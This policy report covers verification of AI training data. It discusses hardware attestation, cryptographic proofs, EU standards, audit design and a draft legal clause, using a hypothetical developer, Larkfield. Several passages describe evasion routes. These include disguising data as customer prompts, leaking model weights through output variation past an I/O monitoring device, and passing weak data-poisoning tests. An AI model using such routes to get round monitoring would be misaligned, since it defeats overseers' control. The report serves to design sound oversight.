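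*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world that would hash everything entering or leaving. The developer and the auditor would not have to trust each other's electronics, because passive splitters would divide the light in the optical cables so that each could check what the other's equipment was sending. The auditor could later pick any hash and require the developer to supply the underlying data to a secure facility.

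Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop a developer from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work. Their record of incoming traffic could also help check that Larkfield's manifest is complete, because it would cover files that Larkfield left off. If Larkfield downloaded a pirate library after the device was in place, it would have to account for the hashes. But the design does not restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic, so Larkfield could disguise the books as customers' prompts. It could also have stored them on site before the device was installed, or carried them in on a disk.

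A developer could also hide messages in a model's outputs, using the slight variation in its answers from run to run as a code. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Nobody has built the device yet, and it would also require guards or cameras to rule out other connections.

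### Hardware and cryptographic proof compared

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the custody problem, because a false proof fails verification no matter where the developer produces it. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that current methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
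|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 11% to 24% for protected training on eight GPUs; up to 6% more for fingerprinting in a one-GPU test | About 1,000 times the work of a fine-tuning step; perhaps 500,000 times for full training |
| Largest demonstration | Full training at 124 million parameters and fine-tuning at 8 billion, each on one GPU | Single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip makers, their keys, the measured program and whoever holds the machine | Standard cryptography and the proof software |

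### Uses that fit now

The best current use of secure hardware is to run an agreed scan on confidential data. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an equivalent system for testing models. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor her encrypted test, to a protected environment that hides each side's material from the other. The environment runs the test and releases a single result, with a signed report that binds the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

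The prototype ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. It was slow and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU, mainly because the protected environment had no GPU. The same work cost $2.61 on an unprotected CPU. Based on the later Blackwell figures, a version with protected GPUs should be far cheaper.

To scan training data, Larkfield would supply its data files instead of its weights, and the auditor would bring a list of pirated books or a classifier for pathogen protocols. She could keep the list secret, which matters if it would show a developer how to evade the scan. Both sides would first read the program that does the comparison and agree on what it may release, such as the number of matches in each category, because a program with unrestricted output could leak the data. The signed result would include the data's fingerprint,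 so Larkfield could not later claim that the scan covered a different collection.

The amount of computation looks manageable. In experiments by Chantasantitam and colleagues, fingerprinting took about 2.5 milliseconds per record on one processor core. At that rate, fingerprinting the roughly 9 billion documents in K2-Horizon's pretraining data would take about six hours on 1,000 cores, plus the time for the scan.

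Custody of the machines is also easier to arrange for a scan than for a training run. The text of a frontier dataset takes up roughly 60 terabytes, which Larkfield could encrypt and send to a neutral site. Both Larkfield and the regulator have reason to prefer such a site, because Larkfield might be able to forge the result if it held the machines, and the regulator might be able to read the data if it held them. The scan would still miss any files that Larkfield withheld.

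Attested fine-tuning on rented machines is a second good fit. The small firm with the hiring tool could fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model on a cloud company's machines and show a regulator which job applications it used. The overhead would be small, and the firm would never have physical access to the hardware. The firm would still need separate evidence about the base model's training data.

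Schnabl and colleagues also describe how a protected server could attach a signed report to each answer, showing which model produced it. A regulator could use these reports to confirm that customers are getting the model whose training or audit Larkfield attested, even when Larkfield keeps the weights secret.

Requiring attestation of frontier pretraining would be premature. Nobody has demonstrated it across thousands of GPUs, and a developer with its own data centre would have custody of the machines for the whole run.

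## What it takes to turn a guarantee into a legal duty

A method can work well in an experiment and still be a poor basis for a legal duty. Researchers usually test it with people who want it to work, but a law also binds companies that would rather not comply and can afford good lawyers. Other regulated industries have learned, often from scandals, what makes a duty enforceable.

### Five tests

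A regulator must be able to check compliance without taking the company's word for it. For the same reason, auditing standards encourage accountants to ask a bank directly about a client's balance. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after two Philippine banks said that documents showing €1.9 billion of its money were false. Its auditor had approved its accounts for years. A publisher with its own delivery records can confirm what licensed training data it supplied, but for most web pages no outside party has such records.

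Somebody must also be answerable if the claim is false. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Many parties handle training data, so Larkfield could blame a contractor, who could blame a website. The EU's Code of Practice helps a little by making developers of systemic-risk models allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. But a company could allocate all four without making anyone answerable for its manifest.

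The cost of compliance has to be proportionate to the risk. EU accounting law requires audits of medium-sized and large companies but lets each country decide whether small ones need them. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run can afford checks whose cost would stop a university group from releasing a model.

A compliance test must be hard to pass without doing what the law requires. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU's public summary of training data is weak by this standard, because a developer can fill in every box with vague answers.

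Finally, the duty should still apply when methods change. The European standard for sterile medical devices sets a maximum chance of one in a million that a living microbe remains on the device. Manufacturers can meet this limit with steam, gas or radiation. By contrast, a rule about "the training dataset" would already be a poor fit for reinforcement learning.

These tests can conflict, because an exact requirement is easier to check but goes out of date sooner. The EU usually handles this by putting the aims in a statute and leaving the details to technical standards.

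### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. For AI, two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standard. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this means it is up to public authorities to show that a company does not comply with the law.

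This matters when the evidence is hard to get. Suppose the small firm with the hiring tool follows a standard on data quality, and a rejected applicant complains that the data was biased. The authority would have to show that the firm broke the law despite following the standard. If the standard required only documents about the firm's process, the authority might have to analyse the data itself.

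The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including dataset quality and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by 21 October 2026 only one harmonised standard was out (European Parliament Research's *AI Act*). That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and has applied since 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. But the standard covers how a company organises its work, so following it is not evidence that any particular dataset is sound.

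The standard closest to Article 10 is the unfinished prEN 18284. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the project from the German standards body DIN, describes metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. These metrics could give officials the numbers that the Act lacks, but they would not show whether a developer had declared all its data.

For data poisoning, the relevant draft is prEN 18282, which national bodies put out for comment in mid-2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate provisions on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving data poisoning, as well as on "poisoning resistance testing" and acceptance criteria. Much will depend on how strong an attack a system has to withstand in those tests. If the final standard let each company choose the strength, a company could test its system against four planted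 examples and still gain the presumption.

Objections may come too late to change the first version. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under a temporary fast track, CEN and CENELEC can skip the vote if the enquiry goes well and address the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The fast track is an understandable response to the delays, but it could let a weak poisoning test have legal effect until somebody revises it.

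Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, says that anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry. But the Commission has said that it cannot publish the drafting committee's minutes because of personal data protection and copyright. A complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory led to an official inquiry (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025)). In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her concern applies to data poisoning because whoever sets the strength of the test would in effect decide how much protection the law gives.

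During the inquiry, the European Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the standards, and whether it would replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications". Such specifications would let the Commission set a number that the industry's experts would not agree on.

None of this yet applies directly to frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The delay has one advantage for duties on training data, because an early standard would probably have treated good paperwork as sufficient, and the presumption of conformity would have made that hard to challenge.

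### Who audits, and who pays

Most companies that sell high-risk AI systems will assess their own compliance, and the AI Act does not oblige developers of general-purpose models to hire an auditor. A duty that relied on auditors would need a way to approve them. In the EU, national accreditation bodies check that testing and certification firms are competent and impartial. For AI, they can use ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard listed in the Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). The standard sets requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, but auditing training files takes other skills, such as tracing a licence and recognising a pirated book.

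Payment is the harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Some rules limit the damage, such as the EU law that normally makes listed companies change their auditor after ten years. A more thorough remedy is to take the choice away from the company. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement was due to the payment, but a regulator could copy all the changes together.

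Auditors also need the power to inspect without warning. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a valid European certificate. The German firm that certified it, TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such firms had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices. Newer EU rules require at least one unannounced visit every five years. For training data, the equivalent is to check files chosen at random, so that the developer cannot predict which ones will be examined.

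### Secrecy, penalties and record-keeping

Officials and auditors who see a manifest would have to keep it confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and delete that data when they no longer need it. The EU's directive on trade secrets allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. A company therefore cannot refuse a request merely because its data is secret, though it can dispute whether the request is necessary.

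The AI Act's fines for misleading answers apply to negligent mistakes as well as deliberate lies. Their deterrent effect depends on the chance of detection. Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of €20 billion, which makes the maximum fine of 3% €600 million, and hiding a pirate library saves it €100 million in licences. Lying then saves the company money, on average, if the chance of detection is below one in six. Higher fines would lower that threshold, and so would personal liability, because a director who might go to prison has reasons to be careful beyond the company's finances.

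The developer also has to keep the evidence after the training run ends. Storing the roughly 60 terabytes of text in a 15-trillion-token dataset would cost only about $144,000 over ten years at $20 per terabyte a month, a typical cloud price. Video would cost far more. A harder problem is that other laws sometimes require the developer to delete data, such as when a person asks for her data to be erased or a filter finds an image of child abuse. The developer could then keep the file's hash and a note of why it was deleted, but an auditor could no longer check what the file had contained.

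### The dispute over disclosure

Authors and other rightsholders want to know which works developers used. According to *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), these groups' concerns led the European Parliament to propose the duty to publish a summary. In a 2025 draft report, Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, called for an itemised list of the protected works in training data. The legal case for disclosure is strong because EU copyright law lets companies mine text that they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and an author cannot check either condition without knowing whether a developer used her work.

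Nearly every web page is a protected work, and most have no registered title or owner. A full list for a frontier model could have billions of lines, and few authors would find their work in it. A lookup service would serve them better, because an author could submit her text and learn whether it matched anything in the manifest. Developers fear that attackers or competitors would use such a service to map their data, but they could limit the number of searches and verify each user's identity. A "no" could still be wrong if the manifest were incomplete or inaccurate.

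Civil society groups mostly ask for summaries that outsiders can test. Warso and colleagues at Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a template covering the exact size of the data, each dataset's share of the total, the owners of private databases and a weighted list of the top 5% of domains (or 100,000 domains) for each type of data. They argue that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding this information, which people also need to protect their personal data, investigate discrimination and repeat scientific experiments. They also argue that secrecy helps large companies get preferential licensing deals.

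The value of a domain list depends on its length. In FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from 4 million domains, the top 1,000 domains account for 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28%, according to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*. A small company that lists 1,000 domains, as the EU template allows, could therefore omit the domains that most of its pages came from. Even a long list would show only which sites were in the data, not which of their pages.

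Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's dataset in 2023, citing competition and safety, and xAI has made a similar argument in court against California's disclosure law. The argument is convincing for the proportions of a data mixture and the design of filters, which can take years of experiments to get right, but less so for the names of large websites. Hugging Face points out that in 2021 Google DeepMind published the top 20 domains in one of its datasets, although companies had less at stake then.

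Confidential access resolves much of this objection. A regulator can inspect a manifest without publishing it, and the developer can keep the files on its own machines so that the regulator doesn't become a target for hackers. But this helps a novelist only if the regulator will also answer her questions, and the AI Office has said that it will not check individual works. Rightsholders are therefore right to see secrecy towards the public as a real loss, even when officials can see everything.

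Developers' complaints about the burden are more convincing for small companies. Hugging Face, which hosts many of their models, warns that complicated procedures could exclude well-meaning developers with few resources. But voluntary documentation has not worked well. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face's site, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard short description of a model. A size threshold seems a better way to reduce the burden than making the duty optional.

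Some researchers would rely less on disclosure and more on verification. Brundage, Dreksler and their co-authors want independent auditors to have deep access to developers' confidential information, and Schnabl and Hugenroth's team would have secure hardware sign the results. No method yet works at frontier scale against a developer determined to deceive, which is a good reason not to demand proof of everything. An audit is still worth having if it catches careless record-keeping.

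Other critics fear that certificates will give false comfort, as happened when patients with PIP implants relied on a certificate that concerned the company's procedures far more than the silicone. The attacks by Luck and colleagues on published certification schemes support this fear. The best reply is to make certificates narrower. An auditor could certify that 3,000 random entries matched their files, and the law could forbid the developer to advertise this as proof that its model is safe. Even then, customers may read more into the certificate than it contains.

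### A draft clause

One proposal tries to satisfy several of these groups. Before training, the developer commits to a manifest, and afterwards an accredited auditor may open random entries. As a legal text, it might read:

1. Before each stage of training, the developer shall lodge with the authority one commitment to a manifest, and state the number of entries and their total size. The commitment shall be binding and reveal nothing about the data.
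2. The manifest shall have an entry for every item that the developer will use in that stage. An item is a document, image, recording or other unit with a single source. Each entry shall give the item's hash, size, source, date of acquisition, and licence or other legal basis.
3. If the developer collects or generates data during the stage, it shall lodge a further commitment each day.
4. The developer shall state the hash of the weights with which the stage begins, and identify the manifests for the data behind them or declare that it has none.
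5. At the end of the stage, a named director shall declare that the developer used no data outside its manifests.
6. The developer shall keep the manifests and items for ten years after release. If another law requires it to delete an item, it shall keep the entry and record the reason.
7. The authority shall appoint an accredited auditor and pay her from a levy on developers. She may choose entries at random, in proportion to their size, after the developer has lodged the commitment.
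8. The developer shall produce each chosen entry and item within ten working days, with proof that the entry belongs to the commitment. An entry fails if the item is missing without a recorded reason, does not match its hash, or has a false source or legal basis.
9. The auditor shall publish the number of entries that she opened and the number that failed, and keep the rest confidential.
10. A developer that intentionally or negligently makes a false declaration is liable to a fine. The authority shall publish a list of acceptable hashing and commitment methods and keep it up to date.

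Without the definition of an item, Larkfield could comply by putting a million web pages in one file and describing their source as "the web".

Sampling entries in proportion to their size also makes a large difference. Suppose Larkfield lists 4 million pirated books of 100,000 tokens each in a manifest of 9 billion items and 15.1 trillion tokens. The books are only 0.04% of the items, so a simple random sample of 3,000 items would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. But they are 2.6% of the tokens, so a sample of 3,000 weighted by size would include about 80 of them.

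### How the clause does on the tests

The auditor can check hashes with certainty, and she can check licences by asking the publishers. Sources on the open web are harder to check because there is no independent record of them. If all 3,000 entries pass, she can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the declared data, by size, would fail the same checks.

Responsibility for the declaration is clear because a named director signs it, but responsibility for an individual entry is less clear. If a supplier forges a licence, the entry fails, but Larkfield pays no fine unless it was negligent. That seems fair, and it gives Larkfield a reason to check its suppliers.

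The cost is modest for a frontier developer. At 20 minutes an entry and $200 an hour, 3,000 entries would cost $200,000. Storing the text for ten years brings the total to about $350,000, or 0.35% of a $100 million training run, not counting the cost of building the manifest. The same cost could exceed the entire budget of a small fine-tuning project, so the clause needs a threshold that exempts small projects.

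The clause should also remain fairly usable as technology changes. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a method that had once been standard. A statute that named SHA-1 would have needed an amendment, but under this clause the authority only has to change its list. Daily commitments let the clause cover the data from reinforcement learning, though not the graders.

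The clause is weakest at preventing a developer from passing without doing what it is meant to require. It makes the records very difficult to alter afterwards but does not connect them to the training.

### A dishonest developer

Larkfield could commit to a manifest that omits the pirate library, train on the library anyway, and pass every random check, because the auditor can open only entries in the manifest. The director's declaration would be false, but someone would have to discover that by other means.

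As a rough check, the authority could compare Larkfield's electricity and chip records with the number of calculations that training should have taken. For a standard language model, that number is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. But the pirate library in the example would add only 2.6% to the calculations, and failed runs and restarts could easily hide an increase that small.

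Larkfield could also train first and lodge the commitment later, leaving out any data that might embarrass it. Choi and colleagues' method partly addresses this by deriving the random starting weights from a hash of the data. The clause could require this step for pretraining and require that checkpoints be saved. A checkpoint of a 375-billion-parameter model is about 750 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 of them would need little more storage than the text. Checking them would still require repeating some of the training.

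The clause therefore mainly protects against carelessness and later cover-ups, but it also has some value against developers who lie. A vague public summary lets a developer argue that it never denied using a book, and the declaration rules out that argument. It would also give an employee who knows about the pirate library a specific false statement to report.

### An open-weight release

For open-weight models, the auditor would need to open the entries before release, because no authority can recall published weights. An audit that finds pirated books a year after release can lead to a fine but not to an effective withdrawal. Auditing first would delay publication by some weeks, which a company could bear more easily than a volunteer project.

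Open release also has an advantage, since anyone can hash the published weights and confirm that they match the developer's records. If the developer publishes the data too, as the Swiss institute largely did for Apertus, outsiders can open as many entries as they like. The clause could exempt such developers from the levy and the appointed auditor, but not from the commitment, which shows that nobody has changed the files since it was made.

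Keeping records for ten years is a problem when the developer is a temporary research group. The model may stay in use long after the group has dissolved, with no one left to produce the records. Depositing them with a national library or archive would solve this for text, if copyright law allowed the institution to hold it.

### A model built on another company's base

The small firm with the hiring tool may have a perfect manifest for its 50,000 fine-tuning examples and know nothing about the trillions of tokens behind its base model. The clause lets it declare that it has no manifest for the earlier data. Refusing models with such gaps would be stricter, but it would exclude most small firms, which cannot compel a large or foreign developer to open its records. The Commission's guidelines already generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if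 the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

Honest firms need this exception, but Larkfield could abuse it. It could have a foreign subsidiary train a base model on the pirate library, then fine-tune the result at home and truthfully declare every example it used. To prevent this, lawmakers could treat companies under common control as one developer, as competition law often does. That rule would not cover an unrelated group that publishes a base model without any records. Larkfield could build on that model, declare that the records are missing and comply with the clause, even if the base model was trained on the pirated books.
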